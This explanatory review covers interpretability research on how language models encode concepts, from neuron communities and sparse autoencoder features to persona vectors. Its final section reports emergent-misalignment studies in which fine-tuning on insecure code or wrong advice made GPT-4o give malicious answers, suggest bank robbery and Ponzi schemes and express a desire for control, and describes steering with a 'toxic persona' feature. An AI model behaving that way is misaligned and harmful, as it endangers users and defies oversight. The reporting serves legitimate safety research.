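The divergence is zero if the model's probabilities don't change. Suppose a model gives one word a probability of 90% and another 10%. If an intervention changes these to 70% and 30%, the divergence is 0.12. If it changes them to 30% and 70%, the divergence is 0.79.

A community had to pass three tests on the same prompt and in the same layers:

| Test | Neurons set to zero | Required divergence |
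|---|---|---|
| Necessity | the community | at least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | all others in those layers, except the always-on neurons | at most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | all in those layers, except the always-on neurons | at least 0.7 |

The test of layer necessity matters because some layers barely affect some predictions. In such a layer, any group of neurons would look sufficient, because removing all the others would barely change the prediction.

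Attention and all the other layers keep working during these tests, so a community that passes explains only what certain layers contribute to a prediction.

The six-neuron community for vowels after "an" is a clear example. After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction was "essential". Without the six neurons, it was "crucial", which makes sense but can't follow "an". On this prompt, at least, the six neurons seem to handle the grammar, while other parts of the model handle the meaning.

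The community passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended in the article "an". Shilov and colleagues also checked the reverse, using 8,000 random prompts that ended in "an". Removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons usually changed almost nothing. When they kept the six and the always-on neurons but removed all the other neurons in the same six layers, which have 86,016 in total, the median divergence was only 0.053. The few prompts that didn't depend on the community included common expressions such as "to give you an example", for which the model may have another way to reach the answer.

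To see how the six neurons make up for one another's loss, the researchers tried all 64 possible subsets on 100 prompts, with the rest of the six layers switched off except for the always-on neurons:

| Community neurons left working | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| Layers 2, 8, 12 and 13 | 0.65 |
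| Layer 14 | 0.68 |
| Layers 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 can produce most of the effect by itself, but the others can produce it without that neuron. Shilov and colleagues describe this as "redundant voting". Not every community is redundant. In a group of seven neurons that copies a name from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

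### How much of the model the groups cover

Across all six settings of γ, at least one community passed the tests on 10.3% of the held-out prompts. This includes prompts where the community explains the contribution of only one layer. The share falls to 8.7% if the community must explain at least four layers, and to 3.3% if it must explain at least twelve. Many of the communities are very small, and those with at most 16 neurons cover 6.7% of prompts.

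Some of the 10.3% coverage would occur by chance. In a separate run with one million prompts, Shilov and colleagues swapped neurons between communities in the same layer, so that each community kept its size and layers but lost its particular combination of neurons. The shuffled communities covered about 3% of prompts, against 9.9% for the real ones. A shuffled community may pass just because it includes one very important neuron, and this has many chances to happen with thousands of communities and many possible sets of layers. The real communities still covered more than three times as many prompts, so the combinations matter.

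In the same run, Shilov and colleagues repeated the search with neurons ranked by how active they were instead of by their influence on the prediction. These communities covered only about 2.7% of prompts, slightly less than the shuffled ones. The comparison is a little unfair, since the shuffled communities still consisted of neurons selected for their influence. But it suggests that neurons that are strongly active together often don't work together.

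### What the groups do

Shilov and colleagues had a language model sort 5,281 communities by what they do. For each community, they gave it up to 100 prompts, with the studied model's predictions before and after they removed the community.

| Job | Share of communities | Share of explained prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| Suppressing a particular token | 19.5% | 19.6% |
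| Formatting | 9.3% | 19.4% |
| Topic | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Completing a word | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Grammar | 2.9% | 15.3% |
| Other | 5.3% | 2.5% |

Most communities of neurons affect particular tokens, phrases or rules of form. One raises the probability of "each" at the start of the phrase "each other", but not in other contexts. Another, made up of two neurons, lowers the probability of the word "fraction". A third, with nine neurons, affects whether the model writes "is" or "are" after "there". Without those nine, the model continued "Ten cards are put into five envelopes so that there" with "is".

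Few communities track what people would call a high-level trait. The best candidates are the topic communities, which promote the vocabulary of a subject such as football or abstract algebra. Some numerical communities are also quite abstract. One community of 42 neurons supports multiplication and division in ordinary sums, prime factorisation and unit conversion, so its prompts share an operation rather than a set of words.

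The 9.0% for topics could be too low, because the language model had instructions to choose that label almost as a last resort. A community that fitted both "topic" and "common phrase" would have been labeled a phrase. The phrase category also includes communities whose word choice depends on the meaning of the sentence, which aren't purely mechanical. Shilov and colleagues warn that the labels may be inaccurate or too broad, and regard the classification as an illustration.

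The method also favours low-level functions. To be found, a community has to strongly affect the model's prediction of the next token. A rule about "an" does that, but a topic may only make hundreds of words slightly more likely, and the model can still infer the topic from the rest of the text when the neurons are removed. The search would also miss any trait that depends on more than 128 neurons, and frequent behaviours leave more evidence in the graph than rare ones.

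The search also covered only the final position of each prompt. In "2+5=", some neurons may process the 2 and the 5 as they appear, and others may add them at the end. The search could find only the neurons that add them.

The algorithm also puts every neuron in exactly one group at each setting of γ. If a neuron helps with both football and plurals, the algorithm has to put it in only one of those groups, and it may split up neurons that belong together. Pooling the six settings allows some overlap, but only between groups from different settings.

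The choice of γ made a large difference. The best single value covered only 5.7% of prompts, while the six together covered 10.3% and 14 covered 10.4%. The communities also depend on the choice of text, and the search may miss a group whose job rarely comes up in the prompts. The true share of predictions that rely on small groups could therefore be higher than the 10.3% found in this one model.

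### Starting from a question

Studies of specific questions have found groups of neurons that look more like concepts. For example, Arora and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chat version of the model, 50 questions about cities and state capitals, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A model can answer this by going from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin.

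An attribution method similar in purpose to Shilov and colleagues' picked out 257 neurons for the Dallas question. Arora and colleagues chose 23 whose automatic descriptions seemed especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups. Four groups stood for "capital", "state", "Dallas" and "Texas", and the other two for saying a capital and saying "Austin". The categories matched those that other researchers had found in a different model with transcoders, which makes it less likely that they are an artifact of one method.

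The researchers then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted the group's label for every group except "state". When they suppressed the two "Texas" neurons, the model named another state's capital, as expected if those neurons carried the intermediate step.

In a separate test on all 50 questions, changing only one of the neurons for saying a capital was enough in most cases to switch the answer from the capital to the state. The layer-14 neuron in the "an" community is another example of how a single member can have a large effect.

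This is good evidence that small sets of neurons can carry a meaningful step in the model's reasoning, but not that neurons naturally fall into such sets. The researchers chose the groups themselves, with the expected categories in mind, and left out 234 of the 257 neurons. The labels are also approximate. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and the description of one "Austin" neuron is about words ending in "un". Arora and colleagues say the field still needs principled ways to cluster the neurons in a circuit.

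Their results on grammar need less interpretation. The model's preference for a singular or plural verb stayed almost the same after they mean-ablated all but about 200 neurons. Shilov and colleagues found only nine neurons that control the choice between "is" and "are" after "there", but their test was less strict because they left the neurons in all other layers untouched.

An experiment on gender shows what can go wrong when a clustering algorithm groups neurons and there is no baseline. In *NEAT*, Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025) averaged GPT-2 large's internal representations of 2,000 biographies to get one vector for male stereotypes, and did the same for female ones. They then fed each vector into the model and looked for neurons that affected the probability of gendered words such as "king" and "mother".

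Switching off neurons chosen one at a time had a specific effect. The intact model correctly identified the gender of 98.4% of men and 95.1% of women from their biographies. After the researchers switched off the 11 neurons most closely tied to male words, it correctly identified 5.0% of men and 99.2% of women, because it nearly always answered "female". Switching off the 11 neurons for female words had the opposite effect.

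Kavuri and colleagues also grouped the neurons with k-means and switched off whole clusters. The algorithm used only one number for each neuron, its activation on the vector, so each cluster was a set of neurons with similar activations. Accuracy fell for both genders, in the most extreme case to 16.8% for men and 9.7% for women. The researchers conclude that these neurons link gender to pronouns.

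That conclusion is hard to accept. Under their scoring rule, every answer counts as either male or female. A model that had lost the information about gender would answer without regard to the person's gender, so its accuracy for men and its accuracy for women would add up to about 100%. They add up to 26.5%, so the model must have been systematically wrong, and the clusters don't explain why. Kavuri and colleagues don't report a comparison with equally large random sets of neurons, so the damage might have little to do with gender.

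### When the design forces neurons to specialise

One way to get clearer groups is to limit how many neurons can be active at once. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories and allowed only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each feed-forward layer to be active at a time. They then looked for the smallest set of neurons that could reproduce a prediction with all the others set to zero.

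Eleven neurons in the whole network were enough to give "eat" 95% of its original probability as the next word after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". They included neurons for the words at the end of the prompt, a neuron for hunger and neurons that promote verbs. When the researchers forced the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value, "eat" became much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" became more likely. They repeated the search with 15 other prompts and found sets of at most 50 neurons for 14 of them, with a median of 12.

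Unlike Shilov and colleagues' communities, these sets explain complete predictions. But each set applies to a single prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that the same sets recur as units. The model is also tiny and handles only children's stories.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained an ordinary, dense layer to imitate one of the sparse ones. Each dense neuron combined about 150 of the sparse neurons. Ordinary training may not distribute features this way, because this dense layer had to compress an existing layer. If it does so similarly, an ordinary model would have no small group of neurons dedicated to a trait such as hunger, and researchers would have to look for the trait in the pattern of activation across a whole layer.

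## Do related concepts have similar internal patterns?

A network could represent different animals with similar activation patterns even if it has no small group of neurons for animals. Its pattern for "dog" would then be closer to its pattern for "wolf" than to its pattern for "lorry". To test this, researchers need a measure of how similar two patterns are and an independent standard for which things are related, such as people's judgements or a list of categories.

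### Neurons that two words share

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, measured how many neurons two words share. For each word, they had a language model write sentences about it, half factual and half like short stories. They ran 400 of these sentences through Pythia models, along with 1,000 sentences about other words, and scored each neuron by how well its activation alone separated the two sets.

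The score is called average precision. All the sentences are ranked by the neuron's activation, highest first. For each sentence about the word, precision is the share of sentences up to and including it that are about the word, and the score is the average of these shares. If there were only three dog sentences and they came first, second and fourth, the shares would be 1, 1 and 3/4, and the score would be 0.92. A neuron that ranked the 1,400 sentences at random would score about 0.29. Fedzechkina and colleagues call a neuron an expert on a word if it scores above a threshold, which they varied from 0.5 to 0.9.

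They use "neuron" more broadly than most researchers, since they also count the outputs of attention and the numbers that the feed-forward part adds to the residual stream. A neuron can be an expert on many words, and the similarity of two words depends on how many experts they share:

overlap = experts on both words ÷ experts on at least one of them

The researchers compared this overlap with MEN, a collection of human ratings of how closely pairs of words are related. For 1,000 pairs, they calculated the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if both measures put the pairs in the same order:

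| | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | 0.70 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 0.77 |
| Pythia, 12 billion | 0.79 |
| Best result with single-word vectors | 0.25 |
| Agreement between people | 0.84 |

The comparison with single-word vectors is uneven because those vectors came from the model's last layer after it had processed one word without context, while the experts came from hundreds of sentences. But *ExpertLens* (2026), the published version of the study, reports that the method also outperforms vectors for whole sentences and sparse-autoencoder features, and that it matches the level of agreement between people.

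The measured similarity between words matched human ratings best at the lowest threshold, 0.5, which includes many loosely selective neurons as well as the few specialised ones. This is partly because the smaller models have so few specialised neurons that many pairs of words share none.

### Categories and their members

Fedzechkina and colleagues then tested ten categories with four members each. For animals, they found the neurons that were experts on "cat", "dog", "cheetah" and "horse", and calculated what share of them were also experts on "animal". As baselines, they paired each category word with the members of a randomly chosen category, or with four random words. In the largest Pythia model, the results included:

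| Category word | Its own members | Members of a random category | Four random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| vehicle | 73.6% | 14.6% | 6.1% |
| vegetable | 69.3% | 10.9% | 6.1% |
| animal | 42.5% | 8.3% | 0.6% |
| occupation | 32.3% | 5.7% | 2.6% |
| Average of all ten | 58.5% | 8.3% | 5.8% |

The category words share neurons with their members far more often than chance predicts, but the members overlap more with each other than with the category word. For example, "motorcycle" and "bicycle" overlap more with each other than either does with "vehicle".

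The categories formed early in training. In the largest Pythia model, the average share rose from about 0.1% after the first training step to about 5% at step 512 and 60% at step 4,000. At step 4,000, the model was less than 3% of the way through training and had processed about eight billion tokens. Word vectors keep changing until after 100 billion tokens, so the model seems to group words into broad categories long before their exact positions settle.

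Until about step 36,000, most of a word's expert neurons also changed from one checkpoint to the next. The relations between words were probably already in place while the neurons that carried them were still changing, since the categories were present at step 4,000. Fedzechkina and colleagues think the changing experts suggest that the model hadn't yet acquired knowledge of meaning, but that is hard to reconcile with those early categories.

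The sentences may be flawed because the instructions for writing them included a dictionary definition of the word, and definitions often name the category. The definition of "poppy" describes it as a herb, and one of the sentences begins "Poppies are herbaceous plants". If many sentences about carrots contain the word "vegetable", a neuron that responds only to that word could count as an expert on both carrots and vegetables. Sentences about dogs may also mention cats. Removing every sentence that names the category or another member would make the test stricter. The researchers also didn't ablate or steer the shared neurons, so they can't say whether the model uses them.

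### Neighbourhoods in a dictionary

Other researchers have looked for related concepts among the directions that a sparse autoencoder learns. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a single-layer transformer. They reported that the autoencoder split the layer's 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

In 2024, Anthropic did the same with Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and listed the nearest neighbours of some of its features, measured by cosine similarity. Near the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge were features for Alcatraz, the Golden State Warriors and the 1906 San Francisco earthquake. Such lists suggest that related concepts have similar directions, but they don't prove it, because every feature has nearest neighbours and a reader can usually find something that connects them.

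Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, counted how often each pair of features in a Gemma 2 autoencoder was active in the same stretch of 256 tokens, and clustered the features by these counts. Features in the same cluster had similar directions much more often than in shuffled data. The researchers called the clusters lobes, after the lobes of the brain. One lobe was active mainly on code and mathematics.

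The lobes mostly correspond to kinds of document. Two features can share a lobe just because both are common in computer code. Similarly, the two neurons in the earlier example had a very high z-score but nothing in common beyond being mathematical. The lobes are therefore good evidence that features from similar texts have similar directions, but much weaker evidence that features in the same lobe are related in meaning.

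### Categories as shapes

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park et al., 2024) predicts how the directions for a category and its members should be arranged. It uses the vectors with which a model scores possible next words, after rescaling the space they lie in. A property such as being an animal gets a vector ℓ, chosen so that the vector for every animal word extends along ℓ by exactly ℓ's length, while the vectors for other words don't extend along it at all.

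Since birds are animals, the vector for birds should also extend that far along the vector for animals. In symbols,

ℓ(animal) · ℓ(bird) = ‖ℓ(animal)‖²

and therefore

ℓ(animal) · (ℓ(bird) − ℓ(animal)) = 0

Park and colleagues predicted that the step from "animal" to "bird" would be at a right angle to the animal direction. Three alternatives, such as mammal, bird and fish, form the corners of a triangle. Four form a tetrahedron, and larger sets form the same kind of shape in more dimensions. The team tested more than 900 WordNet concepts in Gemma and Llama 3 and found angles close to those they had predicted.

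Nava and Wyart obtained similar angles from word co-occurrence, but the right angles can appear even without that. Suppose the vectors for dog, wolf, owl and robin have length 1 and are all at right angles, so that no two of the words are closer than any others. The averages of these vectors fit the definition:

| | dog | wolf | owl | robin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
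| bird | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| bird − animal | −1/4 | −1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Multiplying the first and last rows entry by entry and adding the products gives zero, which means they are at a right angle. But the arbitrary pair of dog and robin would give the same result, because the angle only reflects that one list of words contains the other.

A better test uses words that played no part in calculating the vector. In this example, a fifth animal at right angles to the other four would extend no distance along the animal vector, but if the model groups animals together, the fifth should extend about as far as the others. Park and colleagues also ran this kind of test and found that held-out words generally did extend along their category's vector. This result is much stronger evidence than the right angles that the models group words by category.

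### Splitting and absorption

The features in a dictionary also depend on the autoencoder that finds them. Bricken and colleagues noticed that a larger dictionary often replaces one feature with several narrower ones that have similar directions, which they called feature splitting. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured this in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, using the first letters of tokens in Gemma 2 2B. They compared a dictionary of about 4,000 entries with one of about 65,000. For each letter, they took the tokens that activated its entry in the small dictionary and counted the entries in the large one that were active mostly on those tokens. The median was 579 entries per letter. A tight cluster of similar entries may therefore be a single feature of the model that a larger dictionary has split.

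Absorption is harder to notice, because it hides relations between features. Suppose a model processes the token "snake" and represents two facts about it, that it starts with "s" and that it is the word "snake", as perpendicular directions of length 1. An autoencoder with a separate entry for each fact needs an activation of 1 in both, so the sparsity penalty is 2λ. If the snake entry instead points halfway between the two directions, an activation of 1.41 in that entry alone reconstructs the token's representation equally well, with a penalty of only 1.41λ. Training can therefore favour an entry for words starting with "s" that is inactive on "snake", even though the model has represented the first letter.

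In one of Gemma's dictionaries, the main entry for "s" was inactive on 682 tokens that start with that letter, and an entry for the fragment "st" was active on 306 of them. Someone could conclude from these activations that the model doesn't treat "st" words as a kind of "s" word.

The result depends heavily on how many entries the autoencoder can use for each token. For the dictionary of about 65,000 entries, Zhang and colleagues measured how often a letter's broad entry was active when a narrower entry for the same letter was:

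| Active entries per token | Broad entry also active |
|---|---|
| 40 | 41% |
| 160 | 91% |
| 640 | 99% |

At 40, the hierarchy looks broken, and at 160 it looks nearly perfect. At 640, the broad entry is almost always active with the narrower one, but it no longer represents a single letter because it is active on at least half the tokens of about nine letters. Gemma was the same in all three cases. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) derived requirements for a good hierarchy from research on taxonomies and used them to evaluate autoencoders. They also found that absorption, including a softer form that varies by degree, systematically damages the hierarchies.

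### Parents that are merely large

One way to find hierarchies in a dictionary is to look for entries whose activity falls within another's. If an entry for CNN is active almost only when an entry for news media is, the model might represent CNN as a kind of news medium. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 269,580 entries from 36 autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B. For each entry, they looked for the smallest other entry that was active on at least 70% of the first entry's tokens, and treated it as a possible parent.

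They then had a language model write a rule for each of the two entries and tested the rules on new tokens. The pair counted as a true category and member only if the parent's rule matched the child's tokens and the child's rule did not match the parent's other tokens.

When the parent was active on less than 1% of all tokens, 70% of the pairs passed. The entries for CNN and Reuters, for example, had a parent for news media. Only 3% of pairs passed when the parent was active on more than 10% of tokens, and 87% of the entries that had a parent had one this broad. An entry that is active very often can contain many others without being related to them. If an entry were active on a random 70% of tokens, it would contain about 70% of any other entry's tokens.

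The study also found that a child and its parent usually had nearly perpendicular input directions. There can therefore be a close relationship between when two entries are active even if their directions aren't similar, and a search based on cosine similarity alone would miss most parent-child pairs.

Experiments with artificial data show that a hierarchy can appear even when the data has none. Zhang and colleagues trained autoencoders on partly overlapping clusters of points in two dimensions, none of which was inside another. For clusters near the centre, the entries that together covered one cluster also covered, on average, 92–95% of its outer neighbours. In the other direction, the figure was only 70–73%. Someone who didn't know how the researchers made the data could mistake the central clusters for broader categories.

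*Tree SAE* (2026) proposes a filter for false parents. The filter checks both when two entries are active and how they contribute to the copy of the model's activations. In one example, three entries seemed to be children of an entry related to time. Two scored high on the contribution check, while the third, which had no connection with time, scored much lower. This example doesn't show how often the filter is right. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest a simpler remedy, which is to consider only rarely active parents and test them with a written rule.

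The dictionary's categories often differ from people's. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the entry for the letter "b" was usually also active on tokens such as "getBean" and "listBox", so it detects roughly a "b" near the start. Weekdays also had entries, but most weren't nested within the entry for time. Most of this evidence comes from a spelling task with single tokens, and categories in running text might match people's better.

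### Other seeds and untrained networks

If a cluster of features belongs to the model, it should reappear when researchers train a second autoencoder on the same activations. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, had only about 30% of their features in common. The transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained for Gemma had the same problem.

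This makes it risky to rely on any single entry, but clusters might be more stable than their members. One autoencoder could divide a region for animals by species and another by habitat, and both could still find the region in the same place. To test this, researchers would have to compare whole clusters from different runs instead of matching individual entries.

A more serious objection is that autoencoders may find interpretable features even in a model that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with random weights. The resulting features often scored about as well on automatic interpretability tests as those from trained models. Even a random network gives different words different activations, so an autoencoder can find a feature that is active only on, say, "river".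 That feature is easy to label, but the label describes the text rather than anything the network learned.

Heap and colleagues leave open the possibility that trained networks contain meaningful features. They recommend comparing results with those from a random network, and measuring how abstract the features are as well as how easy they are to label. For example, a feature that responds only to the English word "river" is less abstract than one that responds to mentions of rivers in several languages.

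The first checkpoint in the Pythia study is a control of this kind. After one training step, the overlap between words' experts had no significant correlation with human ratings. In the largest model, "colour" was the only one of the ten category words that shared any experts with all four of its members, and the share was only 1.2%. Training must therefore have produced the similarities found later. The control doesn't rule out that category names in the sentences inflated those similarities, because an untrained network wouldn't have a neuron for the word "vegetable" either.

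### Circles and other curves

Related concepts can also lie on a curve. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B arrange the days of the week in a circle, so Sunday is next to Monday. Changing a day's position on the circle changed the models' answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

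No single direction can represent this arrangement. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. Their values along the direction that points to Monday are:

| Day | Value |
|---|---|
| Monday | 1 |
| Tuesday and Sunday | 0.62 |
| Wednesday and Saturday | −0.22 |
| Thursday and Friday | −0.90 |

If a model represents the days of the week as evenly spaced points on a circle, Tuesday and Sunday have the same cosine similarity with Monday, so a probe in Monday's direction can't distinguish them. Monday and Thursday look almost like opposites, although both are weekdays. An autoencoder might give each day its own entry, and a researcher who grouped entries by cosine similarity would link Monday to Tuesday but not to Thursday. The researcher would have to look at all seven days together to see their order.

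Researchers call such curved sets manifolds. In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) searched for them without assuming any particular shape. They took activations at 100,000 token positions from each layer of several models and reduced each list of activations to 50 numbers, using a method designed to keep neighbouring points together. They then used a clustering algorithm to find dense regions of at least 50 points. Unlike k-means, which puts every point in a cluster, this algorithm treats isolated points as noise.

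Across models and layers, a median of 45% of tokens belonged to a cluster. The share fell from about 65% in early layers to about 40% in later ones, where one might expect the most abstract concepts. The clusters were not very distinct, with a median separation score of 0.27 on a scale from −1 to 1. Tokens outside the clusters could still be related to their neighbours, since activations can vary gradually from one meaning to another without gaps. The sample of 5,000 sentences would also miss any concept that came up fewer than 50 times.

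The clusters were similar in Qwen models of different sizes, but only weakly similar between model families. Fedzechkina and colleagues, however, report that their results are stable across models. The two findings are compatible because Fedzechkina's study compared the relations among familiar words, while the clusters included every kind of token. Different models may all represent dogs as similar to cats but group punctuation and word endings differently.

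### Meaning or similar contexts?

Words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar contexts, so a network that learned only about contexts would also put "dog" near "wolf". The match between Pythia's neurons and human ratings therefore doesn't show whether the network learned meanings or only contexts. In *Don't Count, Predict!*, Baroni, Dinu and Kruszewski (2014) tested word vectors that an older method had learned only from which words occur near each other. Their correlation with the MEN ratings was about 0.80, roughly the same as for the largest Pythia model. The MEN ratings measure how related words are, and related words, like "river" and "water", don't always have similar meanings.

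Opposites would be a better test. "Hot" and "cold" occur in many of the same sentences, so they score as similar on a measure of context, but a measure of meaning should also reflect that they are opposites. A high overlap between their expert neurons would suggest that the neurons mainly track context or the shared topic of temperature.

Many clusters don't reflect meaning. Specht and colleagues used a language model to label the clusters they found, and it classified 45% of those in Llama 3.1 8B and 53% of those in Qwen3 8B as syntactic, meaning that they depend on grammar or word form. Clusters that combined syntax and meaning became more common in later layers. An informal post, *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, reports that in GPT-2 and Gemma, specialised features tracked syntax while the representation as a whole clustered by meaning.

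Labels can make features seem more similar in meaning than they are. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) tested every feature with "coffee" in its label on words for types of coffee. All the features were active on at least one token, but only five were active on "macchiato". The features active on "cappuccino" responded only to its fragment "app". Grouping these features by label would put them all in a coffee cluster, although some may share little more than responses to a few word fragments.

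Translations provide stronger evidence that clusters reflect meaning, because a word and its translation look different and seldom occur in the same text. Specht and colleagues clustered English and Mandarin tokens together, then checked whether translated sentences activated the same clusters. They found the most sharing in Qwen, less in Llama and none in GPT-2, whose training text was almost entirely English. Similar contexts may still play a part, since "dog" and its Mandarin equivalent each occur near their own language's word for a lead. But to put the two words in the same cluster, a model has to match patterns of use across languages, which it can't do just by learning which words appear together.

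## Are character traits encoded by groups of neurons?

Researchers have also looked for directions and groups of neurons that encode a chat model's character traits, such as sycophancy. So far, the directions have been easier to identify.

### Persona vectors

A persona vector is the difference between a model's average activations when it shows a character trait and when it doesn't. Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 with traits such as sycophancy and evil. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) applied the method to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta.

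To find the vector for empathy, the researchers had another language model write five pairs of system prompts, which are instructions given to a chatbot before a conversation starts. In one pair, the first prompt asks for compassion and genuine care, and the second asks for detachment and a focus on facts. The other model also wrote 40 questions, such as how to support a friend who has just lost a job. Llama answered every question under each of the ten prompts, giving 400 replies.

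Some replies don't follow the prompt, so a third model rated each one for empathy from 0 to 100. The researchers kept replies to the empathetic prompts only if they scored above 50, and replies to the detached prompts only if they scored below 50. They averaged the activations over all the tokens of each reply, and then over all the replies of each kind. At each layer, the persona vector is

v = average with the trait − average without it

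Both kinds of reply answer the same questions, so the subtraction removes most of what depends on the topic.

Steering with a positive multiple of v should strengthen the trait, and steering with a negative multiple should weaken it. The vector can also be used to measure the trait. Before the chatbot had written anything, Karny and colleagues predicted how empathetic it would be by calculating how far the activations at the end of a new system prompt extend along v.

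Chen and colleagues also used the scale to study fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning can change a model's character by accident. To check for this, a researcher averages the activations before and after fine-tuning and calculates how far the average has moved along v. Suppose a layer had two dimensions and v were (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. A shift of (1, 2) would move the average 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2 along v. A shift of (4, −3) is more than twice as long but would move it 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. They found that models that had moved further along a trait's vector during fine-tuning tended to show more of that trait.

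Developers could therefore use persona vectors to watch for drift and filter out training data that would induce an unwanted trait, as Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026) note in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) suggests that steering with a negative multiple of the vector could correct a shift that has already happened.

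None of this reveals how many neurons carry the trait. A persona vector is a direction in the residual stream, and every neuron in the earlier layers can contribute to it. If u is the vector scaled to length 1, the neurons' share of the difference along u is roughly

Δ₁(V₁·u) + Δ₂(V₂·u) + …

where Δ is the difference in a neuron's average activation between the two kinds of reply, and V is its output weights. Ten neurons that contribute 1 each and 10,000 neurons that contribute 0.001 each both add up to 10. Someone who has only the vector can't tell these cases apart, and attention contributes to the vector as well. A researcher would have to calculate each neuron's term to find out whether a small group dominates.

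Ma and colleagues measure traits with persona vectors instead of personality questionnaires, because rewording the questions can considerably change a model's answers. They prompt a model to show a trait, to avoid it, and to answer neutrally, then calculate how far the neutral activations lie along the vector from the trait-avoiding activations to the trait-showing ones. If the trait-avoiding replies score 10, the trait-showing replies score 90 and the neutral activations lie a quarter of the way along, the model's score is 10 + 0.25 × 80 = 30. These scores were more stable than those from questionnaires, but they can still be wrong, and the method assumes that behaviour changes in proportion to distance along the vector. Ma and colleagues' theory of how persona vectors combine starts from a similar assumption.

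### Bad traits that appear together

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. Afterwards, the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this effect emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, they produced 6,000 questions with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers, and fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each kind. They then tested the copies on 44 unrelated prompts, counting a reply as misaligned if it showed an intention to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Every kind of wrong advice produced broad misalignment, but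 the correct advice did not. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money.

The fine-tuned models could have been copying the style of the wrong answers, since a language model had written them. To test this, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. During this training, the model produces its own replies and receives only a score for each. Rewarding wrong answers still led to broad misalignment. In its reasoning, the model sometimes described itself as a different character, such as one with a "bad boy persona".

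To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million entries on activations from its middle layer. They ran the 44 prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning and picked the 1,000 entries whose average activation had increased most. Then they steered with each one and kept the ten that affected misalignment most.

The strongest of the ten is active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. It is also active on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) that ask the model to play a character. Wang and colleagues call it the toxic persona feature. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o made the model give misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced misalignment, which OpenAI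 says almost disappeared in the model trained on insecure code, though some remained in the model trained on bad legal advice. OpenAI also reports that steered replies sometimes made no sense or stopped abruptly.

The researchers suggest that GPT-4o had learned many kinds of character from its original training text. Strengthening a villainous character makes the model more likely to give bad car advice, which lowers the loss during fine-tuning. But it also makes the model behave badly in other ways that a villain would. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, offer some support for this. They found similar features in four models with public weights, and steering with single features made up to 62% of an aligned model's replies misaligned. When they searched a million web documents for the kind of text behind the features,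 they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Several bad traits appear together after narrow training, but they don't behave as a single trait. Steering with the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but no more factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase factual errors. The directions of the ten features were more similar to one another than those of random entries, but clearly distinct. Each set of wrong answers also produced its own mixture of bad behaviour. Models trained on insecure code more often expressed a desire for control, while models trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice.

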